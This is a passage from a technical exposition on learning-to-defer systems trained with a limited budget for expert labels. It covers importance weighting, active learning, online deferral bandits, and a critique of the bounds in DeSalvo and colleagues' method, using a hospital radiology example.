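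The simplest way to train with missing expert labels is to leave out their loss terms, but in the additive loss this has the same effect as recording each missing label as an error, because an expert who was wrong has no term either. If an expert is right on 90% of examples but labels only 20% of them, the expert's term appears on 18% of the examples, and training treats the expert as 18% accurate.

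What this does to the system depends on whether the other options suffer equally. In two-stage training, let ρ<sub>j</sub> be the probability that the table contains option j's result, where option 0 is the fixed predictor. Averaged over similar images, the logistic loss without fees becomes

$$-\rho_0\,b\,\log q_0-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\rho_j\,a_j\,\log q_j$$

where b is the predictor's accuracy on those images, a<sub>j</sub> is expert j's, and the q's are the router's shares. Each share is now proportional to accuracy times sampling rate. If all the rates are equal, the common factor drops out and the router learns the right shares. On the image where the predictor, generalist and radiologist have accuracies of 0.70, 0.85 and 0.95, a 20% rate for all three gives weights of 0.14, 0.17 and 0.19. The targets are still 0.28, 0.34 and 0.38, as with the full table. The rate may differ between kinds of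 image, provided that on each kind it is the same for every option.

The predictor breaks this balance because its results are available for every image. A hospital that uses all of them, with a 20% rate for the doctors, has weights of 0.70, 0.17 and 0.19. The predictor's target rises to 0.66, and the router leaves the image to the predictor although both doctors are more accurate. It would consult the radiologist only on images where the predictor was right less than 19% of the time. Discarding four fifths of the predictor's results would restore the balance but waste useful data.

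Unequal rates also distort the choice between doctors. If the hospital asks the generalist to label 30% of images and the radiologist to label 20%, their weights are 0.255 and 0.19, so the generalist looks better.

### Why single-stage systems defer too little

In single-stage training the imbalance is built into the loss. The term −log p<sub>y</sub> needs only the true class, which the hospital has for every example. The experts' terms need labels that are mostly missing. If the hospital asks every expert at the same rate ρ, the best shares become

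$$p_k=\frac{\eta_k}{1+\rho\sum_i a_i},\qquad p_{K+j}=\frac{\rho\,a_j}{1+\rho\sum_i a_i}$$

The ranking of the experts stays the same, so the system can still pick the best one to ask. But it defers only if ρ times that expert's accuracy exceeds the probability of the most likely class, which is never below one half when there are two classes. Even if the two doctors split all the images evenly between them, each doctor's rate ρ is only 0.5. The radiologist's apparent accuracy is then 0.475, so the trained system would never defer.

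This bias arises when a loss has no term for an expert's error, because the loss then treats a missing label as a wrong answer. The one-vs-all loss and the loss with separate heads have one term for a right answer and another for a wrong one, and a missing label adds neither. If the hospital asks an expert about a random 20% of similar images, the average of the expert's terms shrinks to a fifth, but it is still lowest when the predicted accuracy equals the expert's true accuracy. These losses can therefore handle randomly missing labels without correction.

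PiCCE has the opposite problem. It uses the highest-scoring expert among those who are right, so it depends on how often multiple experts are right about the same image. A table with one answer per row doesn't contain this information, and reweighting its entries can't recover it.

### Importance weights

For the additive loss, the usual correction is to count each label that was bought more heavily. If the hospital had a 20% chance of asking the expert, each answer counts five times. Out of 10,000 images, the expert might read 2,000 and be right on 1,800, and 1,800 times five is 9,000, the number expected from a full set of readings. In the single-stage loss, with I<sub>j</sub> equal to 1 if the hospital asked expert j and 0 if it did not, the corrected form is

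$$L=-\log p_y-\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{I_j}{\rho_j}\,\mathbf{1}[m_j=y]\,\log p_{K+j}$$

Weighting the loss from each requested label by one over the probability of requesting it gives an estimate that equals the loss with all labels present, on average over the random choice of whom to ask. The idea comes from survey statistics, where Horvitz and Thompson published it in 1952. DeSalvo and colleagues use it in two steps, first drawing an expert and then deciding at random whether to request that expert's label. If the first step draws a given expert with probability 0.5 and the second requests the label with probability 0.4, the weight is 1/(0.5 × 0.4) = 5.

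The probability of asking the radiologist about an image must be known and above zero. If the radiologist never reads images from the night shift, weighting cannot show how accurate the radiologist would be on them. Once the probability accounts for what is known about the image, the decision to ask must also be unrelated to whether the answer will be right. If the radiologist declines some difficult images for reasons that the input does not record, the remaining answers come from easier cases, and weighting them overestimates the radiologist's accuracy everywhere. The hospital can still use the true class to decide whom to ask, since it knows the class beforehand, as long as the weights use the resulting probabilities.

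### The price of the correction

Importance weights remove the bias but add noise. Montreuil and colleagues derived how much noise the weights add when advice sources (extra information that a system can acquire for an expert) are missing. Their calculation assumes only that an outcome is observed with a fixed probability that doesn't depend on its value, so it also applies to missing expert labels.

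Take n similar images. Let Z be 1 if the expert is wrong and 0 if the expert is right, let c be the expert's error plus fee, and let C be the constant that keeps the weights in the loss positive. Training with importance weights on C − c amounts to estimating the expert's average cost, and the variance of that estimate satisfies

$$n\,\mathrm{Var}(\hat c)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Z)}{\rho}+\Bigl(\frac{1}{\rho}-1\Bigr)\bigl(C-\mathbb{E}[c]\bigr)^2$$

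The part with Var(Z) is the noise from having fewer answers. The part with C comes from chance variation in how many answers the hospital buys. Suppose an expert is always right and the hospital asks about each of 1,000 images with probability 0.1. It expects 100 answers but could easily buy 110. Each answer counts ten times, so the expert would appear to be right 110% of the time. Montreuil and colleagues also note that the estimate fluctuates even when the outcome never changes.

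For an expert who charges no fee and is wrong 5% of the time, C can be 1. At a query rate of 10%, the formula gives 0.0475/0.1 + 9 × 0.95², or about 8.6. If the hospital instead puts the weights on the expert's errors and estimates the error rate directly, 0.05 replaces 0.95 in the second term, and the total is about 0.5. With every label present, both methods give 0.0475.

| Query rate | Variance × n, weighting correct answers | Variance × n, weighting errors | Standard errors with 1,000 images |
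|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.7 and 0.7 points |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 3.2 and 1.0 points |
| 20% | 3.85 | 0.25 | 6.2 and 1.6 points |
| 10% | 8.60 | 0.50 | 9.3 and 2.2 points |

A standard error of 9.3 points is nearly as large as the ten-point difference between the hospital's two doctors. Buying exactly 100 answers, instead of deciding at random for each image whether to buy one, would make the overall average more stable. But the router needs estimates for small groups of similar images, and the number of answers in each group would still vary.

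The additive logistic loss weights experts' correct answers, which is noisier than weighting their errors for any expert who is right more than half the time. The mean absolute error loss can weight errors instead. The 2023 and 2025 forms of this loss are equivalent when every expert label is available but not when some are missing, because the 2023 form multiplies each expert's term by one minus the expert's cost and the 2025 form multiplies it by the cost. The 2025 form should be much less noisy for accurate experts.

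The logistic loss can be rewritten in a similar way, by assuming that every expert is right and then subtracting the weighted errors. But at a 10% query rate, an expert whose queried answer is wrong gets a weight of 1 − 10 = −9, and the loss on that image can fall without limit. The usual weighting has a milder version of this problem, because one correct answer is counted ten times alongside the class term, which gives the image eleven times its normal influence on the scores.

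A plain average over the answers bought has a variance of about 0.475/n here, slightly lower than weighting errors gives. One-vs-all and separate heads in effect compute this average when the query rate is constant, since they count right and wrong answers alike. Reference-conditional classification, proposed by Montreuil and colleagues, reduces the noise further when some expert's answer is available on every example.

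### Active learning buys a different label

Choosing which labels to collect is an old problem, and several fields have methods for it. These methods differ in what is known beforehand and what counts as success.

| Problem | Known without paying | What a query buys | What the method tries to keep low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with a label budget | Input, true class, predictor's answer | One expert's answer | Loss of the finished system |
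| Active learning | Input | The true class | Error of the finished classifier |
| Online deferral | Input, sometimes also how the predictor did | An answer that the system then uses | Total loss, including cases handled while learning |
| Deferral with a deployment budget | Often the full training table | An answer on a new case | Loss of the finished system, within the limit |

Active learning starts with unlabeled examples and requests labels for the most useful ones. A classic method, CAL, keeps every classifier that agrees with the labels collected so far and requests a new label only if those classifiers disagree about the example. If they all agree, CAL can infer the label without requesting it.

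In active learning, the hospital would pay a panel to diagnose an X-ray. With a label budget for deferral, it already has the diagnosis and pays to learn whether the generalist would have reached it. DeSalvo and colleagues must decide which expert to ask as well as whether to ask, and one expert's answer does not determine what another would have said. But because the classes are already known, they can train a predictor on all the data and see where it fails without querying any experts. Their selective querying algorithm adapts an active learning method that uses importance weights.

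The distinction is less clear when the expert is always right, because the expert's answer then also reveals the true class. In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2026) study a system that receives one question at a time and either guesses, without learning whether it was right, or pays an infallible expert for the answer. Each question is a point in d-dimensional space, and each class occupies a convex region. Their cautious method guesses only if the new point lies inside the convex hull of earlier points that the expert put in one class, so it never makes a mistake.

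Réveillard and colleagues measure success by regret, the amount by which the system's total result falls short of that of a benchmark that knows every answer. The cautious method's regret grows like (log T)<sup>d</sup> over T questions, where d is the dimension of the inputs. For 10,000 questions, that is about 9 in one dimension and 85 in two. In five dimensions it is over 66,000, more than the number of questions, so the guarantee is uninformative. Text embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, so the paper offers a version for them that guesses more freely.

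### Online deferral learns while it works

In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among actions and sees only the result of the chosen action. Deferral becomes a bandit problem when the system has to learn on live cases. If it sends a patient's case to the generalist, it learns how the generalist did but not how the radiologist would have done, and the generalist's answer affects the patient's care.

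In *Online Decision Deferral under Budget Constraints*, Reid, Sühr and colleagues (2024) study how to choose between a fixed model and one human for each of T cases. The model is free, and the human's total charges must stay within a budget B. Under pure bandit feedback, the model's performance is visible only when the model decides. Under what they call full information, it is visible even when the human decides. In both settings, the human's performance is visible only after the human is consulted.

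Their method extends an algorithm from *Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks* (Agrawal and Devanur, 2015). For each new case, it estimates how well the model and the human would do and what the human would charge, using more optimistic estimates where it has little data. It then subtracts a penalty from the human's estimated reward. The penalty rises when spending runs ahead of the budget and falls when spending is behind. With 10,000 cases and money for 2,000 consultations of equal cost, the penalty might be 0.25 at some point. The system would then consult the human only if it expected the human to be at least 25 percentage points more accurate than the model.

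Reid and colleagues' guarantee assumes that each party's expected reward is a linear function of the input's d features, or of a fixed transformation of them. It also requires a budget above roughly √d × T<sup>3/4</sup>, where T is the number of cases. With 20 features and 10,000 cases, this is about 4,500 consultations, which is a lot for a system meant to reduce the experts' workload. The formula leaves out constant factors, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the method may work with a smaller budget. In a simulation with 20 features and 50,000 cases, the formula gives about 15,000 consultations, but the average regret per case shrank with a budget of 8,000.

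They also compared the method with a rule that uses the model's actual performance on each input, but no information about the human, and rejects inputs where that performance falls below the best threshold. When the human was good exactly where the model was bad, the method and the rule did about equally well. When the human's strengths were unrelated to the model's, learning about the human gave the method a clear advantage.

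### What the 2026 methods can see

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows several experts, whose availability can change over time. The system receives only two pieces of feedback: whether the answer it used was right and, if it deferred, what the expert cost. If the predictor names the wrong class, the system does not find out the right one. It therefore has to pick a random action from time to time and correct for this with importance weights. In a hospital, that means occasionally sending a patient's image to a reader whom the system rates as worse.

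The regret bound grows in proportion to T<sup>2/3</sup> × (classes + experts)<sup>3/2</sup>, where T is the number of cases. With ten classes and five experts, the second factor is about 58. If every other constant is 1, the bound falls below one error per case only after about 200,000 cases.

In *To Defer or Not to Defer* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026), questions deferred to infallible experts wait in a queue. A language model answers each question with one of G confidence levels, and the system must learn how accurate the model is at each level. It receives the correct answer only for questions it defers, after they have waited in the queue. The optimal rule is again a threshold on accuracy. If an error has a loss of 1, a review adds a loss of 0.10, and the extra congestion adds 0.15 to the loss on future questions, the system should defer when the model's accuracy is below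 75%. The threshold falls as the queue grows.

The system gets no feedback when it accepts the model's answer, so an early mistake can last forever. Suppose the model is 60% accurate at some level but its first five reviewed answers are all correct, which has an 8% chance of happening. A system that relies on its running average would accept every later answer at that level and never correct the error. Saketos and colleagues use a pessimistic estimate instead. With 10,000 questions, their formula estimates the model's accuracy at 10% after five correct answers out of five. With the threshold fixed at 75%, the system stops deferring only after 40 correct answers in a row. This safeguard is sensible, but it requires many reviews, which is a drawback when they are slow.

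The setting in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a label budget in what the system gets to see. The system predicts a number, such as a temperature, and learns the true value every time, but it sees an expert's answer only if it buys it. It may also correct the answer before using it. If a forecaster is always three degrees too high, the system can learn to subtract three and make the forecasts accurate. Until it does, the forecaster looks bad, so the method accounts for its corrections being incomplete when it decides whether to buy an answer. On four test streams, it had lower costs, including fees, than seven methods that used the experts' answers uncorrected.

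| Method | Feedback | Growth of regret over T cases |
|---|---|---|
| Reid and colleagues | The chosen party's result, or the model's as well | √T, up to logarithms, if the budget is large enough |
| Dang and colleagues | The chosen action's result | T<sup>2/3</sup>, or √T under a further condition on the scores |
| Saketos and colleagues | The correct answer, late, after deferral | G log T if no level is close to its threshold, otherwise √(GT) up to logarithms |
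| Montreuil and colleagues | The outcome always, an expert's answer if bought | √T log T |

The methods can't be ranked by these rates, because the benchmarks differ. Reid and colleagues compare their method with the best fixed policy that stays within the budget on average, while Saketos and colleagues compare theirs with the best policy facing the same queue. Saketos and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on their rates by more than logarithmic factors.

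### Limits in deployment

A deployment budget applies to expert consultations by the finished system, not to training. The limit can be a total, as in Reid and colleagues' work, or the rate at which people can review cases. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models content moderation, where a post sent to human review waits behind earlier ones. Deferring a post delays others by an amount that depends on the state of the queue. The deferral loss with fixed fees cannot represent this effect because it treats each case separately.

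In online deferral, the deployment budget and the label budget are the same, because each consultation helps decide the current case and also provides a training label. This is efficient if the hospital has to consult someone anyway, but it ties the choice of labels to the needs of today's patients.

### Whether a label budget is a bandit problem

DeSalvo and colleagues call the work of Reid and colleagues the closest to their own, but give several reasons for not following it. The most convincing is that a bandit is rewarded for good answers rather than informative ones. On an easy image that every doctor reads correctly, consulting one earns full reward but gives the router almost no new information. On a borderline image, a wrong answer from the weaker doctor can be just the information the router needs. When the images come from an archive, that wrong answer harms nobody, so a method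 that avoids it gives up useful information for no benefit.

They also argue that low regret does not directly imply anything about how well the final router will do on new cases, which is true for arbitrary sequences of cases. But if the cases are independent draws from one population, a decision rule picked at random from those used during the run is worse than the benchmark, on average, by only the regret divided by the number of cases. The guarantee then carries over to new cases, although it does not limit the number of labels bought during the run. Work on pure exploration, a part of bandit theory, also evaluates only the final choice.

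Reid and colleagues' system can use the free model and never exceeds its budget, so DeSalvo and colleagues' claim that a bandit has to query an expert in every round does not apply to it. The claim does hold if every action is a paid expert. Agrawal and Devanur's algorithm already handles any number of actions, and Dang and colleagues have since produced an online method for several experts, which weakens DeSalvo and colleagues' objection that the approach is difficult to extend to several experts. The complaint that linear reward models are too restrictive is stronger for large language models and other experts whose errors follow no simple pattern. Reid and colleagues offer a neural version for such cases, but their regret bound covers only the linear one.

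The choice between the two approaches depends mainly on whether anyone relies on the expert answers collected during training. If a hospital has an archive of diagnosed images, it can ask the doctor whose answer would be most informative, even if another doctor would be more accurate. Without an archive, it has to learn while diagnosing current patients, and regret is then the right measure because it counts the mistakes made during training.

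## Choosing expert queries in two-stage training

DeSalvo and colleagues find the most informative expert labels in an archive by using a version space, the set of routers that the data have not yet ruled out. They query labels where those routers disagree. If every remaining router gives the radiologist the same share on an image, the radiologist's answer cannot help choose between the routers, so there is no reason to query it.

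### Importance-weighted active learning

The method comes from ordinary active learning, where a query reveals an example's true class. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford (2008), in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, start with a set of classifiers and take examples one at a time. They request an example's label with probability equal to the largest difference in loss that any two remaining classifiers could have under the same label. They weight each requested label by one over that probability. They then remove every classifier whose weighted average loss exceeds the lowest one by more than a slack, which shrinks as examples accumulate.

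The slack keeps noise from eliminating the best classifier. CAL removes a classifier after one mistake, so it can permanently remove the best one if no classifier is perfect.

The method gives larger weights to labels it is less likely to request, but it uses low query probabilities only on examples where the remaining classifiers have similar losses. This limits how much any one label can affect the comparison between classifiers. If their losses differ by at most 0.1 on an example, the method requests its label with probability 0.1 and gives it a weight of 10. The label can then change the comparison between any two of these classifiers by at most 10 × 0.1 = 1.

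Beygelzimer and colleagues tested the method on handwritten 3s and 5s, with 1,000 training images of each. A linear classifier trained with fewer than a third of the labels did about as well as one trained with all of them. They also gave a version for models whose version space is too large to search. It trains ten decision trees on resampled copies of the first tenth of the data, uses their disagreement as a proxy for disagreement across the whole version space, and keeps the query probability at 0.1 or higher. On five standard datasets, this version requested between 40% and 82% of the labels, and its error ranged from 3.1 points below ordinary training to 0.8 points above.

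### One round of the deferral method

The deferral method also has to choose an expert. The fixed predictor counts as one, so a hospital with two doctors has three options. Let n be the number of options. On each training image, the method takes these steps:

1. Draw one option at random, option k with probability d<sub>k</sub>.
2. Find the largest difference between the losses that two remaining routers have for that option. Call it π<sub>k</sub>.
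3. Buy the option's answer with probability π<sub>k</sub>, and otherwise buy nothing.
4. Give a purchased answer a weight of 1/(d<sub>k</sub>π<sub>k</sub>).
5. Find the router with the lowest weighted loss so far.
6. Remove the routers whose weighted average loss is above the lowest by more than the slack.

With the logistic loss, a router that gives option k a share q<sub>k</sub> has a loss of −log q<sub>k</sub> for it. The method divides this by a constant S to keep it between 0 and 1. The difference between two such losses is the logarithm of a ratio, so

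$$\pi_k=\frac{1}{S}\,\log\frac{\text{largest share that a remaining router gives to option }k}{\text{smallest share that a remaining router gives to option }k}$$

Suppose the draw gives each option a probability of 1/3 and selects the radiologist. On this image, the remaining routers give the radiologist shares between 0.2 (router 1) and 0.5 (router 2). With S = 3, the query probability is log(0.5/0.2)/3, or about 0.31. The hospital therefore had roughly a one in ten chance of buying this label. If it buys the label, the weight is 1/(1/3 × 0.31), or about 9.8.

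| Outcome | Added to router 1's total loss | Added to router 2's total loss |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital buys the answer and the radiologist is right | 5.3 | 2.3 |
| The hospital buys the answer and the radiologist is wrong | 0 | 0 |
| The hospital does not buy the answer | 0 | 0 |

A correct answer moves router 2 ahead by 3.0, which is 1/d<sub>k</sub>, the furthest that any answer from the radiologist can move two remaining routers apart. After 100 images, this query contributes 0.03 to the difference between the two routers' average losses.

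The constant S, which divides the loss, affects the number of queries. The theory requires the total loss on an image to be at most 1 after this division. If all three options are right, their three terms add up to at least 3 log 3 = 3.3, so S = 3 is too small. S = 9 is enough if no single term exceeds 3. Raising S from 3 to 9 lowers the query probability to 0.10 and raises the weight to 29. The hospital then buys a third as many labels, but differences between routers also shrink to a third of their former size, so it takes longer to rule out the bad ones.

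The true class does not affect which labels the method requests, because π<sub>k</sub> depends only on the image and the option. The hospital needs the class to check the answer. If it already knew that the generalist almost never misreads healthy lungs, it could skip most queries about the generalist on healthy images, but this method would still make them.

### Paid answers that leave no trace

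A wrong answer adds nothing to any router's loss, and neither does an answer the hospital never bought. If the hospital buys 100 answers from a doctor who is right half the time, training without the 50 wrong ones would produce the same router.

The hospital still has to pay for the wrong answers, because it cannot know in advance which answers will be correct. It wastes the largest share of its money on specialists who are right on only a small part of the data. If a specialist is right on 10% of images and the routers disagree equally on all images, 90% of the money spent on that specialist's labels has no effect on the router.

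A router with a separate accuracy estimate for each expert would use both right and wrong answers. Suppose the remaining routers estimate the radiologist's accuracy at between 0.2 and 0.5. Their losses differ by log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92 if the radiologist is right and by log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47 if the radiologist is wrong. The query probability depends on the larger difference, so it stays at 0.31, but every answer now changes how the routers compare. For each expert, the task is then ordinary active learning with two labels, "right" and "wrong", and the original method applies almost unchanged.

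DeSalvo and colleagues analyse costs of 0 or 1, without fees. With fees, an option's weight in the two-stage loss is its correctness (1 or 0) plus the largest fee minus its own. The hospital can include this fee difference (0.15 for the generalist) on every image and use importance weights only for the correctness.

### Finding the routers that disagree most

If the version space is a list of a few thousand routers, the hospital can compute each one's share and take the largest and smallest. For a continuous family, such as all linear routers of limited size, it has to solve an optimisation problem for each image to find them.

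Finding the largest share is a convex problem, because it means minimising the logistic loss. Finding the smallest share means maximising the same convex function, which is generally not a convex problem, although DeSalvo and colleagues state that the optimisation is convex, and therefore tractable, for any number of options. With two options, the smallest share is still easy to find because it depends only on the difference between two scores. Beygelzimer and colleagues use this in their two-class version, but the argument does not hold for three options.

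A workable substitute is to subtract option k's score from each other option's score and maximise each difference separately. For linear routers these problems are convex, and their solutions together give a lower limit on the share. Using that limit makes the query probability too high, so the hospital buys some unnecessary labels, but the error guarantee still holds.

For neural networks, DeSalvo and colleagues suggest approximating the optimisation with ordinary gradient training. The ten-model version from Beygelzimer and colleagues could also be used. With three options and a minimum query probability of 0.1, no weight would exceed 30. As shortcuts, both groups also propose fitting the best router among all routers, not just the remaining ones, and checking only the latest pruning condition. The main error guarantee does not cover a router that the method should have removed. Beygelzimer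 and colleagues have another guarantee that does not depend on pruning, but it requires a minimum query probability. With a minimum of 0.1, it allows for up to 200 times as many labels as ordinary training.

### How good the resulting router must be

Let N be the number of routers at the start, δ the accepted probability that the guarantee fails, and d<sub>min</sub> the smallest draw probability. After t images the slack is

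$$\Delta_t=\Bigl(\frac{1}{d_{\min}}+1\Bigr)\sqrt{\frac{8}{t}\,\log\frac{2t(t+1)N^2}{\delta}}$$

DeSalvo and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the best router always stays in the version space and every remaining router's expected loss is within 2Δ<sub>T−1</sub> of the best one's after T images. If all options have the same draw probability, 1/n, this becomes

$$\text{expected loss}-\text{lowest expected loss}\;\le\;2(n+1)\sqrt{\frac{8}{T-1}\,\log\frac{2T(T-1)N^2}{\delta}}$$

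With 10,000 images, two options, 2,048 routers and a failure probability of 5%, the logarithm is 37.4 and the square root is 0.173, so the bound is 6 × 0.173 = 1.04. This bound provides no guarantee because the loss always lies between 0 and 1.

Half of that figure comes from an unnecessarily large constant. In the 2008 proof, a single example can shift the comparison between two classifiers by at most 2, and the 8 under the square root is twice the square of that limit. In the deferral version, the limit is 1/d<sub>min</sub> + 1. DeSalvo and colleagues put this new limit in front of the square root but kept the 8, where a 2 would be enough. Using the 2 lowers the bound to 0.52. The same kind of calculation with every expert label gives 0.35, so most of the looseness comes from the worst-case argument and not from skipping queries.

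The hospital would need about 320,000 images to bring the corrected bound down to 0.1. This bound is on the surrogate loss, and converting it into a bound on the deferral loss requires taking a square root, which weakens it further.

DeSalvo and colleagues also prove a sharper bound that uses the variance of the weighted losses instead of their maximum possible size. If the query probabilities average 0.3, this bound is about 0.28 for the same 10,000 images, which is meaningful but still weak for choosing between doctors whose expected costs differ by 0.05.

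The slack also determines when the experts' answers start to affect which queries the method makes. With the first formula and two options, the slack is still 0.52 after 10,000 images, so the method removes only routers that are worse than the best by more than half of the loss's range, and few routers are that bad. Until the slack becomes smaller, the query probabilities depend almost entirely on how much the initial routers disagreed, rather than on the answers collected so far. In their experiments, Beygelzimer and colleagues also tried a slack of 1/√t, which is 0.01 after 10,000 examples. This makes the method far more selective, but the proof no longer covers it.

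### How many queries the theory predicts

The guarantee on the number of queries is

$$\text{expected queries}\;\le\;4\theta\kappa\Bigl(L^*T+O\Bigl(\Bigl(\tfrac{1}{d_{\min}}+1\Bigr)\sqrt{T\log(NT/\delta)}\Bigr)\Bigr)$$

where L* is the lowest expected surrogate loss that any router in the family achieves. The two other constants describe the learning problem. θ is the disagreement coefficient and κ is the slope asymmetry.

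The disagreement coefficient θ measures how widely nearly optimal routers disagree. The distance between two routers is the average difference between their losses, summed over the options. For a given ε, the disagreement on an image is the largest difference in loss, over all options, between the best router and any router within distance ε of it. θ is the smallest number for which the average disagreement over images is at most θε for every ε.

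For example, suppose there are 1,000 routers besides the best one, and each differs from it on only 0.1% of the images. If they all differ on the same images, θ is about 1 and the method doesn't need labels for the other 99.9%. If each differs on a separate 0.1%, every image has one router that disagrees, and θ is on the order of 1,000. The hospital then has to buy labels across all the images, even though each router is as close to the best one as before.

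The slope asymmetry compares the losses that affect training with all the losses. Training sees only the options that are right, but disagreement about any option triggers queries. Two routers could therefore have almost the same training loss on an image and still disagree strongly about an option that is wrong there. For two routers r and r′, let D<sub>k</sub> be the absolute difference between their losses for option k. Then

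$$\kappa=\sup_{r,\,r',\,x,\,y}\;\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n}D_k}{\sum_{k\text{ right}}D_k}$$

If every option is wrong on the same image, the denominator for that image is zero and κ is infinite. DeSalvo and colleagues therefore assume that at least one option is right on every image. A hospital can't ensure this, since any archive of real cases will contain images that the predictor and both doctors misread.

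Even under the favourable assumptions that θ and κ are 1 and L* is 0, the query bound needs a lot of data to be useful. For two options and the same 2,048 routers, adding up the slack over 10,000 images gives a limit of about 39,000 queries, although the method never makes more than one per image. The limit falls below one query per image only after about 180,000 images. With the variance-based proof, the number of queries grows like the cube of log(TN/δ) when L* is 0. Leaving out constant factors, that is about 7,800 queries for 10,000 images and 14,600 for a million. The saving at a million images would be very large, but few hospitals have that many diagnosed images.

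If L* is above 0, the term L*T grows in proportion to the number of images. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed that such growth is unavoidable in active learning. If the best classifier in the family has an error rate of η, there are datasets on which any method needs on the order of ηT labels to match ordinary training on T examples. Large savings therefore require L* to be close to zero, which is a demanding condition for a surrogate loss.

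Real savings can still be much larger than the bound implies. Beygelzimer and colleagues calculate θ for linear classifiers with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. With 25 features and scores between −1 and 1, their formulas give upper limits of 37 for θ and 3.7 for κ, so 4θκ can reach about 550. At that value, the bound is uninformative unless L* is below 0.2%. But the method did well with under a third of the labels on their digit images, which also had 25 features after preprocessing.

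### The slope asymmetry depends on the score range

DeSalvo and colleagues argue that κ has an upper bound that does not depend on how large the router's scores can be. If at least a fraction ρ of the n options are right on every image, their bound for the logistic loss is 4n/ρ. With two options, one of them right, that is 4 × 2/0.5 = 16.

A small example breaks this limit. Suppose only the first option is right, router 1 scores it 5 above the second, and router 2 scores it 6 above. Before scaling, which does not affect the ratio, the losses are:

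| Option | Router 1 | Router 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First option, right | 0.0067 | 0.0025 | 0.0042 |
| Second option, wrong | 5.0067 | 6.0025 | 0.9958 |

The ratio is 1/0.0042, or about 236. Both routers are nearly certain about the right option, so the loss for that option can hardly fall further, while the loss for the wrong option keeps rising with the score.

The mistake is in an averaging step in Appendix C, which assumes that if half of the options are right, they account for at least half of the total difference in losses. This is true on average over all possible halves, but it can fail for a particular half. In the example, one of the two options is right, and it accounts for 0.4% of the difference.

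The constant in the 2008 paper does not have this problem. For the logistic loss with scores between −B and B, Beygelzimer and colleagues give it an upper limit of 1 + e<sup>B</sup>. With two deferral options, the difference between the two scores takes the place of their score, and the same formula holds. The limit is 149 when the largest difference is 5 and 404 when it is 6, with the example in between. κ is finite when the scores are limited and some option is always right, but it grows exponentially with the range of the scores.

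This error affects only the predicted number of queries, because neither the algorithm nor the guarantee on the router's loss uses κ. But with κ = 236 and θ = 1, the bound is below one query per image only if L* is under about 0.1%.

Restricting the scores does not solve the problem, because it also keeps the router's loss from approaching zero. If exactly one of two options is right on each image and the score difference is at most z, κ can reach 1 + e<sup>z</sup> and the best unscaled loss is at least log(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>), so their product is always above 1. After scaling the loss to at most 1, the L* term of the bound allows at least 4θ/log(1 + e<sup>z</sup>) queries per image. For z = 10 and θ = 1, that is 40% of the images, however many there are. So for this loss and a fixed score range, the bound cannot show that the share of images requiring a query falls towards zero.

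### Working within a fixed budget

The method does not take a budget as an input. A hospital that can afford 3,000 readings can choose the initial routers, the slack and the scaling constant, but it can't set the number of labels to 3,000. That number depends on how much the routers disagree, which the hospital learns only during the run.

The simplest solution is to put the images in random order and stop when the money runs out. The error guarantee still applies because it holds for every T at once. If the money runs out after 8,000 images, with 3,000 labels bought, the hospital gets the guarantee for 8,000 images and the remaining 2,000 go unused. If the method reaches the end of the archive with money left, it has been too selective about which labels to buy.

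The hospital could also multiply every query probability by the same number. Halving the probabilities halves the expected purchases for a given set of remaining routers but doubles the weights. With three options, it also raises the factor in front of the square root in the slack from 4 to 7. The hospital could adjust the multiplier during the run, as long as it set each image's probability before seeing the answer and used that probability in the weight.

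The hard part of budgeting for expert queries is predicting the sum of the query probabilities before the run. The actual number of queries varies by chance, but DeSalvo and colleagues prove that it stays close to this sum. If the probabilities add up to 3,000 over 10,000 images, the chance of more than 3,300 queries is at most about 2%.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, start from a total budget. They want to estimate an average rating, using a cheap rater on every item and an expensive rater on some. Let the prices be P<sub>cheap</sub> and P<sub>exp</sub>, V the variance of the expensive ratings, and M the mean squared difference between the two raters. The best constant rate for buying the expensive rating is

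$$\text{rate}=\sqrt{\frac{P_{\text{cheap}}}{P_{\text{exp}}}\cdot\frac{M}{V-M}}$$

unless the cheap rater is so inaccurate that buying every expensive rating is better. Suppose a doctor is right half the time on some group of images, so V is 0.25, and a model predicts for €1 whether the doctor will be right, with M = 0.05. A reading costs €40. The best rate is then 7.9%. With €10,000, the hospital could get predictions for about 2,400 images and buy 190 readings, which would estimate the doctor's accuracy with a standard error of 1.9 points. Spending everything on readings would buy 250 of them and give a standard error of 3.2 points.

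The budget determines how many images the hospital can process, but it does not appear in the formula for the rate. If the cheap rater is more reliable on some images than on others, Angelopoulos and colleagues set the rate for each image in proportion to the rater's typical error on it, up to a maximum of 1. They point out that the best rates depend on quantities unknown at the start, which a real project has to estimate first.

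They estimate a single average, whereas a router needs good estimates for many kinds of image. Their estimator uses a prediction for every item and adds a weighted correction where the expensive rating is available. In deferral, it could also use the known true class. But some corrections would give an expert's term a negative weight, and the logistic loss could then decrease without limit.

Montreuil and colleagues also fixed the number of purchases when they trained systems that can acquire extra information for an expert. At most budgets, buying fewer sources on more records worked better than buying every source on fewer records. This supports spreading purchases over the archive, but the comparison does not test choosing queries by disagreement.

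### Taking prices into account

DeSalvo and colleagues recommend drawing every option with the same probability, because both of their bounds depend on 1/d<sub>min</sub>, which is smallest when all the probabilities are equal. This ignores differences in price. If the two doctors, whose readings cost €10 and €40, were queried with equal probability, the average reading would cost €25, and four fifths of the money would go to the radiologist.

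The full version of the square-root rule from survey sampling also takes account of how variable each doctor's results are. SAS's *The SURVEYSELECT Procedure*, part of the manual for a statistics package, gives it as the allocation with the lowest variance for a given total cost. If both doctors could read any image in the archive, the share of readings to buy from doctor j is

$$f_j=\frac{\sigma_j/\sqrt{P_j}}{\sum_i \sigma_i/\sqrt{P_i}}$$

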